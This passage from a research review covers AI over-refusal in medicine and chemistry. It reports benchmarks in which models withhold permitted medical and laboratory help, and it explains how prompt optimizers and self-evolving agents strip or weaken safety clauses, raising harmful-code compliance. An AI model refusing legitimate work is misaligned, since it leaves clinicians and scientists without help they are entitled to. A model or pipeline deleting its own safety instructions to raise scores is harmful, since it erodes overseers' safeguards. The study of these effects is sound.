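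Most omissions in the study were not refusals, and many had nothing to do with caution. They often concerned counselling or follow-up, and the automated grader counted an action as missing if the model only implied it. The researchers did not test a safety clause, but they did test an instruction with the opposite aim, which asked for complete recommendations. It improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because those tools already had carefully written system prompts. This difference is a reason to test a clause in the product that will use it.

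The best evidence of withholding that does look like caution comes from *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026). Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios in which the medically correct answer was likely to conflict with safety training. In 22 pairs, the same clinical problem appeared once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. In one pair, the patient has ten days left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the psychiatrist a tapering schedule in all five attempts. It declined to give the patient one in all five, though it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription.

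Gringras scored omissions from 0 (a workable answer) to 4 (no engagement at all). Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors. The difference was concentrated in the steps that safety training tends to discourage. Models covered 68.9% of those steps for patients and 82.0% for doctors. They covered 71.2% of the other steps for patients and 72.9% for doctors.

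The system prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant," so the withholding came from training, not a safety clause. Clinicians who identify themselves as clinicians may already have less information withheld than patients do. A clause that tells the model to disregard the user's stated profession could remove that advantage. A clause that exempts health professionals, as Anthropic's clause on children's medicines does, would probably preserve it.

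Three things weaken the result:

- **The wording.** The two versions in each pair differ in tone and in at least one clinical detail, so the stated profession may not explain the whole gap.
- **The grader.** Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, and gave itself a gap of 0.65. Gemini 3 Flash put Opus's gap at 0.06 and the average at 0.22. Where Opus found some harm from omission, Gemini found none in 86.6% of cases.
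- **Blank answers.** GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions and for none of the patients'. This looks like a refusal to help doctors, but 85 of the 86 blanks had run into the test's limit on output length.

### What clinicians say

Clinicians appear to have published few accounts of models refusing their requests. Much of their public criticism concerns advice that is wrong or untested on real patients. The AAFP article tells family doctors about the limits of consumer tools. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco and one of the NOHARM researchers, wrote about the same triage study and a randomized trial of chatbots for the public. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he argues that the real test for these tools is triage in practice, where human clinicians "have the upper hand".

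Mental health is an exception. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied how users and mental health professionals interpret refusals in conversations about emotional support. It counts even a polite redirection to another subject as a refusal, because the person still hasn't got what the situation called for. It calls for clinicians to help design how models refuse, and it criticizes tests that look at one reply at a time. The professionals were judging refusals of people who wanted support, so their views bear more on what patients lose than on what professionals lose.

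The NOHARM paper also reports a trial in which 101 physicians, some with access to GPT-5.4, worked through six cases each. Those with access wrote better plans than those without, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made, and they typically exchanged fewer than two messages with it. These omissions suggest a separate obstacle, which removing safety instructions would not fix.

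### When caution is the correct answer

Some medical questions have no safe answer until the user supplies more information. Gringras included six such scenarios, including a request for an insulin dose without the figure needed to calculate it. On these questions, a clause that makes the model hold back should raise the score, if the grader accepts a justified question or refusal as correct. The 42 incomplete questions in the painkiller test are graded this way. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), a test of drug information, also gives full marks for "I do not know" when no data exist. In one example, a competing system invented a plausible figure for how strongly a drug acts on a target, and the grader marked it wrong.

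Unsafe answers are common enough to matter. Draelos and colleagues found that four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). One model in the painkiller test approved 2,000 mg doses of acetaminophen twice a day because it checked the daily limit but not the single-dose limit.

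Some scores give credit for the warning itself. Zhang and colleagues measure a "safe completion rate", the share of answers that acknowledge the risk and also give substantive, accurate information. An answer that gives a pharmacist the correct dose without a warning fails this measure. A safety instruction that adds a sentence of caution to every answer would raise the score without helping the pharmacist.

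The strictest approach is to refuse all dosing questions. *Aletheia* (2026) is a diagnostic aid for clinicians in places with few resources, and it runs offline on a small model. Its developers consider a wrong dose for a newborn its most harmful possible output. They did not trust a prompt instruction to prevent this, so they wrote a filter that blocks dosing and prescription requests before they reach the model. The filter looks for both a request and a hazard, so clinicians can still mention a drug the patient has already had. In a test on 21 messages, it blocked 9, let 12 through and made no mistakes, but with so few messages its true error rate could still be as high as 16%. The test also counts every blocked dosing question as a success, even when a doctor needed the answer.

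## Laboratory chemistry

Researchers have tested what models know about chemical hazards and whether they help people make weapons or drugs. Few tests count how often models refuse ordinary laboratory questions, and no chemistry test appears to have compared a model with and without a safety clause. The closest evidence comes from biology, where researchers told five models to refuse when in doubt.

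### Legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones

Chemists need to know which chemicals must never be kept together when they fill a waste drum as well as when they stock a storeroom. Toxicity questions are just as open to misuse. A safety officer choosing gloves, a mask and an alarm needs to know how a substance enters the body, how much is dangerous and whether people can smell it in time, and a poisoner would want the same facts.

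Scale-up means making more of a product in a larger vessel. A reaction that stays cool in a flask can overheat in a tank, because the heat it produces grows with its volume, while the surface that lets heat escape grows more slowly. A process chemist asks about this to prevent an explosion, but the question also shows that the user wants to make a large amount of something.

Governments regulate some chemicals, known as controlled precursors, because people can turn them into drugs or weapons. Many have ordinary uses, so a laboratory manager may ask which ones need a licence or whether a substitute exists. The answer could also help a buyer who wants to avoid attention.

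The information needed for safety and the information needed for misuse overlap less in the details. A technician who wants to keep two substances apart needs to know that they react dangerously, but not which conditions make the reaction worst. A model can often answer a safety question completely without giving the information a misuser lacks. A clause that bans a whole subject, such as toxic gases, also blocks the safe answer.

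Evaluators interpret knowledge of hazards in opposite ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats higher accuracy on the toxicity and safety questions in ChemBench, a test of chemical knowledge, as a sign of higher risk. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats correct answers about hazards as a sign that a model is safer to use in a laboratory.

### How a refusal can make a laboratory less safe

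A chemist who gets a refusal can read the supplier's safety data sheet or ask a safety officer, which may take only minutes. The danger is that a hurried or inexperienced person does neither. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which over 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% had moderate to high trust in the suggestions. The survey did not cover what people do after a refusal.

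Zhou and colleagues cite US Chemical Safety Board figures of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024. The figures do not show how many of these accidents better information would have prevented.

A wrong answer can be dangerous too. *LabSafety Bench* tests knowledge of lab safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored 70% on identifying the hazards in a scenario, and models did worse on chemistry scenarios than on biology or physics ones. In one answer, GPT-4o assumed that two substances with similar toxic effects must strengthen each other, when their effects only add up. With models like these, a refusal that sends a student to the data sheet could be safer than an answer. The 19 models tested are now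 old, so current ones may do better.

Extra warnings are not a reliable remedy. The models tended to overemphasize a few alarming hazards and neglect others that mattered. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at identifying hazards, partly because it listed more of them. When the researchers made every model list the same number, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher. An instruction to give more warnings could therefore raise a model's score on such a test without improving its judgement.

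### Knowledge tests that recorded refusals

Knowledge tests usually mark a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't show whether the model refused or made a mistake. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) counted refusals separately. GPT-4o refused 50% of the questions in the paper's laboratory safety category, about 19 of 38, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused none.

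The paper suggests that safety training is the probable cause. But GPT-4o also refused 49.5% of questions about the symmetry of crystal structures, which have no obvious connection to harm. The models replied that they could not answer that type of question, so some of these refusals may reflect low confidence in their ability.

The *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models know how substances smell, found a clearer case. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether one nerve agent has a detectable odour, while Opus 4.5 and the GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models answered. For another hazardous compound, Opus 4.6 answered or refused depending on how the question identified it.

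Opus 4.6 lost only two correct answers to these refusals, which barely affects its overall score. The paper notes, though, that detecting nerve agents is critical for designing protective equipment and assessing exposure. It attributes the refusals to a stronger filter in Opus 4.6, though training could have had the same effect. It also reports that safety filters lowered models' scores on toxicity questions in ChemBench.

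### Tests of harmful compliance

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give answers that break safety policies. Its 500 chemistry prompts are all harmful and focus mainly on explosives. GPT-5 gave a prohibited answer to 12.2% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 to 12.8%, GPT-4.1 to 31.4% and DeepSeek-R1 to 83.4%. GPT-5's rate was 41.8% on pharmacology prompts, which include requests to make controlled drugs. A low rate in one part of chemistry therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

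The test has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It can show which harmful answers a clause prevents, but not which legitimate ones it blocks. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by scoring the accuracy, safety and appropriateness of answers on more than 30,000 samples. It covers knowledge and harmful compliance, but doesn't mainly test over-refusal. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) calls its findings provisional because they had not passed peer review.

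*FORTRESS* (2025) measures both harmful compliance and over-refusal. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. These averages combine chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats with terrorism and financial crime, so they are weak evidence of how the models respond to chemists' questions.

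### Refusals of harmless synthesis questions

Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) measured over-refusal in chemistry in *onepot-Bench 0*. They work for onepot AI, which builds automated laboratories. In one part of the test, they asked models how to make 282 molecules ranging from harmless to banned, 50 of them benign. They used the providers' default API settings and did not test a safety clause.

They separated clean refusals from answers that began to give useful chemistry before the model refused or the provider cut it off. Their refusal rate leaves out these interrupted answers, but a chemist who wanted a complete answer would count both as failures. If p is the share of interrupted answers and r is the refusal rate among the rest, the total share of failures is

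p + (1 − p) × r

The table applies this to models at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets them work longer before answering. The totals are approximate because the published rates are averages over four ways of identifying each molecule.

| Model | Benign: refused | Benign: interrupted | Benign: total failures | Controlled or dangerous: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 5% | 42% | 94% |
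| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 11% | 17% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 0% | 6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 14% | 97% | 100% |

Fable 5's refusal rate on benign molecules rose from 26% at low effort to 39% at high effort. But interrupted answers fell from 32% to 5%, so total failures, which include both, fell from about 50% to 42%.

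Wang and colleagues combine the two sides of the problem in an alignment index:

A = √(c × q)

where c is the share of benign requests that the model answers and q is its average refusal rate across the controlled categories. Muse Spark refused about 95% of benign requests when the question gave the molecule's structure. Even with near-perfect refusal of controlled substances, its index was only about 23%. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% and Fable 5 about 84%. This near tie hides a large difference for the user, because Fable 5 refuses far more harmless requests and makes up for it by refusing more dangerous ones.

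Some of the models' caution seems to come from recognizing particular substances. GPT-5.5's index fell to about 67% on designer drugs, which are often less familiar variants of controlled drugs. Refusal rates also changed with how a question identified the molecule, by about 15 points for one class. The effect of telling a model to refuse dangerous substances may therefore depend on whether the model recognizes them.

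*SafeMol* (2026) tries to train models to respond to what is being asked rather than to the substance involved. For each hazardous molecule, it pairs requests for an experimental procedure with legitimate questions about the same molecule. It reports that models got better at refusing harmful requests and still answered legitimate ones, although some over-refusal remained. This over-refusal was not strongly related to how closely a harmless molecule resembled a hazardous one.

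### RefusalBench

The most careful study of refusals in laboratory science, *RefusalBench*, covers biology. Its 141 prompts form 47 bundles of three, and the prompts in each bundle set the same protein-design task with different targets. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. The researchers checked that prompt length and technical vocabulary did not reveal the risk level.

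In May 2026, the study ran every prompt five times on 19 models with the same neutral system prompt, and a panel of three other models classified the answers. Strict refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The study measures how well a model separates dual-use from benign prompts with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones.

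| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every prompt regardless of risk, which makes it look safest by refusal rate. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, and both refused every dual-use prompt.

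J also has a weakness. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so a high J can mean that a model refuses to help scientists who have good reasons to study dangerous organisms. The researchers also wrote 15 should-refuse prompts with no defensive or medical purpose. When they used these in place of the dual-use prompts, J for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922, because the model refused 96% of the should-refuse prompts but only 17% of the dual-use ones. A laboratory that works on dangerous organisms might prefer Gemini, even though it scores badly on the study's main measure.

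The loss also depends on the task. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. The researchers had ranked the tasks by how directly someone could act on the result, and refusal rates broadly followed that ranking.

### Adding a clause to the biology prompts

A supplement to *RefusalBench* varied the system prompt for 36 of the benchmark's prompts, 12 at each risk level. Five models answered each prompt five times under four conditions, including no system prompt and a strict safety clause. Under the clause, which ends with "When in doubt, refuse," the model must decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents.

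| Model | All prompts refused: no system prompt | All prompts refused: with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% |

The supplement reports benign prompts separately only for the two Claude models, but Nova Pro's minimum refusal rate on them can be calculated from its total. With the clause, Nova Pro refused 156 of 180 runs. Only 120 of the 180 used borderline or dual-use prompts, so at least 36 of the 60 benign runs ended in refusal. The clause therefore raised Nova Pro's refusal rate on harmless biology from zero to at least 60%. If the model normally completed 80% of such tasks, refusals alone would lower its success rate by at least 48 percentage points.

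The same calculation gives no useful minimum for Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek R1, because all of their refusals could have been on riskier prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of benign runs both with and without the clause. Opus 4.7 rose from 83.3% without the clause to 100% with it, a change of ten runs that could come from as few as two prompts.

The clause added few refusals for Claude because most of Claude's refusals were blocks by Anthropic's API rather than text from the model. Nova Pro refused almost nothing without the clause, so the clause caused nearly all of its refusals.

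When another system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. In the student security competition, claims of authorization were also followed by more refusals. The confidence intervals here, 30.1% to 54.3% and 49.0% to 72.9%, overlap, although the supplement reports otherwise. The 60 runs also come from only 12 prompts, so the rise may be due to chance.

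The samples are small, and the clause is broader than many firms would write. One of the three grading models labelled many long, technical answers as non-responsive, so the researchers left that label out of these refusal counts. The experiment shows that one clause can remove most of a model's help with harmless science, but not how the clause would affect answers to chemistry questions.

### Chemical and biological filters

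In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) says that all its recent leading models have had filters that block harmful chemical and biological use. It added a broader biology and chemistry filter to Fable 5 as a second layer. Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and believes it could also speed up expert teams working on new ones.

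Anthropic writes that it "prioritized robustness and coverage" to launch sooner and would improve precision later. This means it initially accepted more blocks on harmless requests (false positives).

When a chemist's request is blocked, Anthropic's apps transfer it to an Opus model, but the API returns a reason for the block unless the developer has set up a transfer. A laboratory that builds its own software could therefore lose answers that a chemist using the app would get.

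Wang and colleagues measured how much this difference can affect scores. Another part of their test has 800 questions about properties of molecules, such as weight or number of rings. They scored Fable 5 on these questions once with refusals marked wrong and once with refused questions sent to Opus 5.

| Reasoning effort | Questions Fable 5 refused | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals sent to Opus 5 | Opus 5 alone |
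|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 85.8% | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| Medium | 60 | 86.5% | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| High | 75 | 87.5% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

At high effort, Fable 5 recovered 8.9 points when the questions it refused were transferred. Without a transfer, it did worse than Opus 5 at every setting, so a laboratory asking such questions through the API would have done better with Opus 5. With a transfer, Fable 5 beat Opus 5 only at high effort, by half a point.

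All 800 questions involve ordinary calculations, so the 75 refusals are false positives, a rate of 9.4%. Most were on questions about biologics, which are medicines made from large biological molecules. Fable 5 scored 60% on the biologics questions when refusals were marked wrong and 95% when refused questions were transferred. Since each transfer can add at most one correct answer, the model must have refused at least a third of these questions. A chemist who works only with small molecules would have seen far fewer refusals.

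Wang and colleagues do not say whether the filter or the model refused, but the refusals were concentrated on biologics, which suggests the biology filter was responsible. Their paper appeared in August 2026, the month Anthropic loosened that filter, so current refusal rates may be much lower. The 85% fall in biology blocks suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, but it is not a false-positive rate. Calculating that would require knowing how many harmless requests the filter received and how many of those it blocked.

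### What chemists report

There is little evidence from working chemists. Wang and colleagues use models to plan syntheses and analyse chemistry data, and they write that refusals "can be a nontrivial barrier" in work related to biology and chemistry. *RefusalBench* describes the same prompts getting useful answers from one provider and refusals from another within a week, on tasks considered routine in the field. Both research groups built tests to measure the problem, but neither reports how many requests were refused in its daily work. Estimating how often chemists lose time to refusals would require laboratory logs.

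How much a chemist loses when a model refuses also depends on how good the answer would have been. Wang and colleagues asked models to predict whether reactions from their own laboratory had succeeded. A simple statistical model trained on the company's data beat every language model on seven of eight reaction types, and Opus 5 did best on the eighth. When models had to choose which of two catalysts would work, none did significantly better than chance on 95 pairs, so a chemist loses very little when a model refuses a question like that.

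## Why prompt optimizers tend to delete safety clauses

An evaluator who finds that a safety clause lowers task performance can still decide to keep it. A prompt optimizer only compares scores, so whether it keeps the clause depends on what the score includes.

### One round of optimization

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the prompt optimizer of that name, which is short for Genetic-Pareto. A firm gives it a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a scoring function and a budget. GEPA sets some tasks aside for validation, which means it uses them only to compare prompts, and it learns from the rest. It then repeats five steps:

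1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. It runs that prompt on a small random batch of the learning tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers.
3. The scoring function gives each answer a number and, where it can, a written explanation, such as the error message from a program that failed.
4. A language model acting as the "reflector" reads the prompt, the record, the scores and the explanations, looks for the instructions behind the failures, and writes a revised prompt.
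5. The revised prompt runs on the same batch. If it scores higher, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

GEPA picks the prompt to revise at random from those that did best on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. A prompt that solves a few unusual tasks can therefore still be revised, even if another prompt has a higher average score. This gives a safety clause only limited protection, because a prompt whose safety clause causes refusals leads on fewer tasks, and GEPA chooses the final prompt by average score alone.

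GEPA works well when judged by benchmark scores. It raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.23 to 54.85 across six benchmarks.

By August 2026, according to its project page, GEPA had extended the same loop to any text that a firm can score, including program code, agent configurations and skills, which are saved instructions that an agent reuses. The page lists more than 50 production uses, at companies including Shopify, Databricks and OpenAI. It also offers a skill that lets coding agents such as Claude Code run the optimizer, so the optimizer could delete a safety clause during a job that nobody thought involved a safety decision.

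### How a refusal becomes an edit

If a firm's test consists only of permitted tasks, a safety clause can lower the score, which doesn't reflect how many harmful answers the clause prevents.

The reflector can also trace a refusal to its cause more easily than a wrong answer. A wrong answer about a drug interaction could come from missing knowledge, a misread question or poor formatting, and the record may not show which. When a model refuses, it often names the instruction behind the refusal, as a Claude Code subagent did when it cited the system reminders. The simplest fix is to delete or weaken that instruction.

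According to *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), GEPA's original loop produces no new prompt from a batch with no mistakes. DSPy, a programming framework that includes GEPA, skipped such batches by default as of September 2025 and gave failed runs a score of zero. The reflector therefore learns from failures, which don't include the harmful answers that a safety clause prevented.

If each batch has five tasks, a clause that makes the model refuse 1% of permitted tasks will produce at least one refusal in about 5% of batches. That rises to 23% of batches if the model refuses 5% of permitted tasks, and 41% if it refuses 10%. Over twenty batches, the reflector has a 63% chance of receiving at least one refusal at the 1% rate, and will almost certainly receive one at the higher rates.

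Suppose a batch contains one such refusal and the reflector deletes the clause. If the model solves 70% of the tasks it attempts and its other answers stay the same, the batch score has a 70% chance of rising, in which case GEPA accepts the edit. On a batch without a refusal, the same deletion doesn't change the score, so GEPA rejects it.

Revisions often change several things at once, and GEPA scores each revised prompt as a whole. A safety clause can disappear because the revision that dropped it also added a useful formatting rule, even if the model's refusals came from its training and deleting the clause did nothing to stop them. A clause can also survive because the revision containing it scores well for other reasons.

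*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs one optimization run on mathematics problems. The starting prompt had one line and scored 0.859 on the validation set. The first revision added two rules about how to write answers and scored 0.8675, a gain of only 0.85 percentage points. The next added a convention for multiple-choice questions and some reminders about the subject, and its score of 0.9185 made it the final prompt. In a run like this, deleting a clause that lowers the score by about a point could easily become one of the revisions. According to the study, a single run doesn't show how stable the result would be.

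Published runs offer little direct evidence that prompt optimizers delete safety clauses, because many start from prompts that have none. In Agrawal and colleagues' question-answering example, the optimizer GEPA started from a one-line instruction and wrote a long guide. That example doesn't show what an optimizer would do to a company's system prompt that already contains a safety clause.

Some runs leave the prompt unchanged. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make a model endorse users' actions about as often as people do. With a limit of about 8,000 scoring calls, no revision scored higher than the starting prompt.

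### An invented selection

Chance affects the comparison between two prompts. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks it attempts, and an optimizer scores two versions of a prompt once each on 100 permitted tasks. One version has a safety clause, which makes the model refuse a share r of the tasks and doesn't change its other answers. The expected success rates without and with the clause are

p₀ = 0.70

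p₁ = 0.70 × (1 − r)

and the clause cost is the difference, 0.70 × r. To find how often the version without the clause scores higher, divide the clause cost by the standard error of the difference:

z = (p₀ − p₁) ÷ √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ÷ 100]

With 5% refusals, the clause lowers the score by 3.5 points and the standard error is about 6.6 points, so z is 0.53. Under a normal approximation, the version without the clause scores higher about 70% of the time. This happens about 54% of the time with 1% refusals and about 85% with 10%.

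These figures split ties evenly between the two versions. The table counts ties separately, because an optimizer may keep the existing prompt when the scores are equal.

| Refusals caused by the clause | Clause cost | Version without the clause scores higher | Tie | Version with the clause scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 points | 51% | 6% | 43% |
| 5% | 3.5 points | 68% | 5% | 27% |
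| 10% | 7.0 points | 84% | 3% | 13% |

At a 1% refusal rate, the optimizer is about as likely to delete the clause as to keep it. Real runs differ from the example in several ways, most of which make deletion more likely.

GEPA scores every prompt on the same validation tasks, which removes some of the noise. In the extreme case, the prompts with and without the safety clause produce identical answers on every task the model attempts under both, so the prompt with the clause can only tie or lose. It loses about 97% of the time if the model refuses 5% of tasks because of the clause, and about half the time if it refuses 1%.

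Scoring many versions of a prompt makes an optimizer more likely to drop the clause. *Explore More, Validate Less*, for example, allowed GEPA 30 full validations in its comparison. If versions differ only in whether they include the clause, and the refusal rate is 5%, a version without it outscores a version with it 70% of the time. When the optimizer scores five of each, the highest-scoring version lacks the clause nearly 80% of the time.

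A larger test makes deletion more likely, because the clause does lower this score and testing on more tasks measures the score more precisely. With 1,000 tasks per version, the chances of 54%, 70% and 85% rise to 63%, 95% and almost 100%.

### Where the pressure is strongest

The more permitted tasks a safety clause makes the model refuse, the more likely a prompt optimizer is to delete it. In a general assistant, the increase in refusals can be tiny: the claude.ai system prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate on acceptable requests by only 0.13 percentage points. At that difference, the version without the clause would win a 100-task test barely more than half the time.

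The same calculation gives a very different result in laboratory biology. The strict clause in the *RefusalBench* supplement made Amazon Nova Pro refuse at least 60% of harmless prompts. If the model solved 70% of the prompts it attempted, its success rate would fall to 28% or less, and an optimizer would almost always choose the version without the clause.

Whether a safety clause survives optimization also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a clause makes a model refuse half of all dual-use tasks and no others. In an office where one task in fifty is dual-use, the clause adds refusals on 1% of tasks. In a test made up entirely of a penetration tester's requests for help with attacks, it adds refusals on 50%. An optimizer could keep the clause in the office but would almost certainly delete it at the security firm, even though the firm's model is more likely to give an attacker useful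 help if misused.

A high refusal rate gives an optimizer a reason to delete a safety clause only if the clause is causing the refusals. Trained refusals, probably including many of those in the student security competition, lower the score of every version of the prompt equally. An optimizer therefore has less to gain by deleting a clause when training already makes the model refuse a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused as many harmless biology prompts without the strict clause as with it.

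Models also respond differently to the same instruction. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) added a safety-oriented system prompt to three models. The prompt made all three safer, but its effect on refusals of 100 sensitive but harmless requests varied by model. An optimizer could keep such a prompt for one model and delete it for another.

### When the score favours the clause

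A safety clause that also permits legitimate work can raise the score. If the gain is as large as Opus 4.6's in Claude Code, the prompt with the safety instructions would beat the one without them on a 100-task test about 87% of the time. But if the gain comes from the sentence that permits authorized testing, the optimizer's reflector can keep that sentence and drop the ban on malicious work without lowering the score on permitted tasks.

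An optimizer is also more likely to keep a safety clause when the score counts caution as correct, as the painkiller test did on its incomplete questions. An optimizer using that test's overall accuracy would have kept the reminder to take care in Qwen2.5-32B's prompt and deleted it from GPT-5.4-mini's. In triage, too, whether an optimizer keeps a cautious instruction can depend on the score it uses.

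GEPA has improved prompts for careful behaviour. In PUPA, one of the benchmarks Agrawal and colleagues used, a system must get outside help with a request while protecting the user's private information. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 80.82 to 91.85 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 78.57 to 94.47. Each revision leading to the winning prompt added more specific guidance. An optimizer can therefore strengthen cautious instructions as well as remove them, if failures of caution lower the score.

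Some firms may need to penalize certain mistakes more than others. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) describes how to do this with GEPA for evidence synthesis, where a model sorts research studies for a review. Its scoring function gives different errors different penalties and returns written feedback to the reflector. The protocol uses that score only during optimization and recommends reporting ordinary measures, such as accuracy, on records the optimizer hasn't used.

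By contrast, *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) ran GEPA with a score based on task accuracy, which is reasonable for finding mistakes in notes. But if a hospital used such a score for a system that answers dosing questions, a clause telling the model to hold back would count against the prompt unless the answer key marked holding back as correct.

Adding a few harmful requests to the test may not be enough to save a clause. Let s be the share of the test that consists of requests the model ought to decline, g the rise in correct refusals that the clause brings, and c the clause cost on permitted tasks. The clause raises the total score only if

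s × g > (1 − s) × c

which means that s has to exceed c ÷ (c + g). Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages give a rough sense of scale. Against an instruction to answer directly, their instruction to refuse has a g of about 8 points and adds about 3 points of refusals on safe requests. If the model would have solved 70% of those safe requests, c is 2.1 points and s has to exceed 21%. With fewer harmful requests in the test, the optimizer would still gain by removing the instruction.

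Gupta and Tanwisuth found that instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses, which also helps to explain why deleting safety clauses is an easy way to raise a score. On a test of permitted tasks, an edit that makes the model refuse less readily raises the score at once, while wording that improves its judgement is harder to find. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest scoring prompts on both readiness to refuse and judgement, and leave open whether an optimizer can improve both together.

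*The Safety Operator* (2026) partly addresses this problem with an automatic search for a better safety instruction that took account of both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Without a safety instruction, attacks succeeded 26.53% of the time and the model refused 11.59% of harmless requests. The best instruction lowered the attack success rate by 2.96 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 4.30). Refusals of harmless requests fell by 0.82 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 9.58 to a rise of 7.94. The evidence for fewer successful attacks is therefore fairly strong, but the instruction could leave refusals unchanged or raise them by several points.

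### Agents that learn from their own experience

No published study, either in general or in medicine, appears to have tested whether a prompt optimizer keeps a safety clause. The security and chemistry studies described in earlier sections didn't test this, though others in those fields may have. A test would need to start from a prompt that contains a safety clause, run the optimizer several times and record how often the final prompt still contains the clause.

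The closest evidence comes from self-evolving agents, which save lessons from their tasks or redesign their own procedures. Like prompt optimizers, they change the instructions or steps a model follows in order to improve task success. The agents in the experiments below did not delete a safety clause, so the results show only that a similar process can weaken refusals.

#### Selection on coding tasks

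*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to selecting prompts by task score. The researchers used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls, to improve a system's performance on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. The search started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and ran for 20 rounds, and they kept the workflow with the best coding results. They then tested the original workflow and the selected one on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

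The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that got working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless. It asked the model for three independent answers, then used another call to choose among them, and that call tended to pick the more detailed answer.

Most of the refusals may have been lost because the chooser preferred any answer to a refusal. If each of the three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, such a chooser would refuse only when all three did, or 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. The model's training hadn't changed, and the researchers had selected the workflow only for its programming scores. Telling the chooser to pay attention to safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

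Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in an agent that keeps a memory. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and saved a summary of strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

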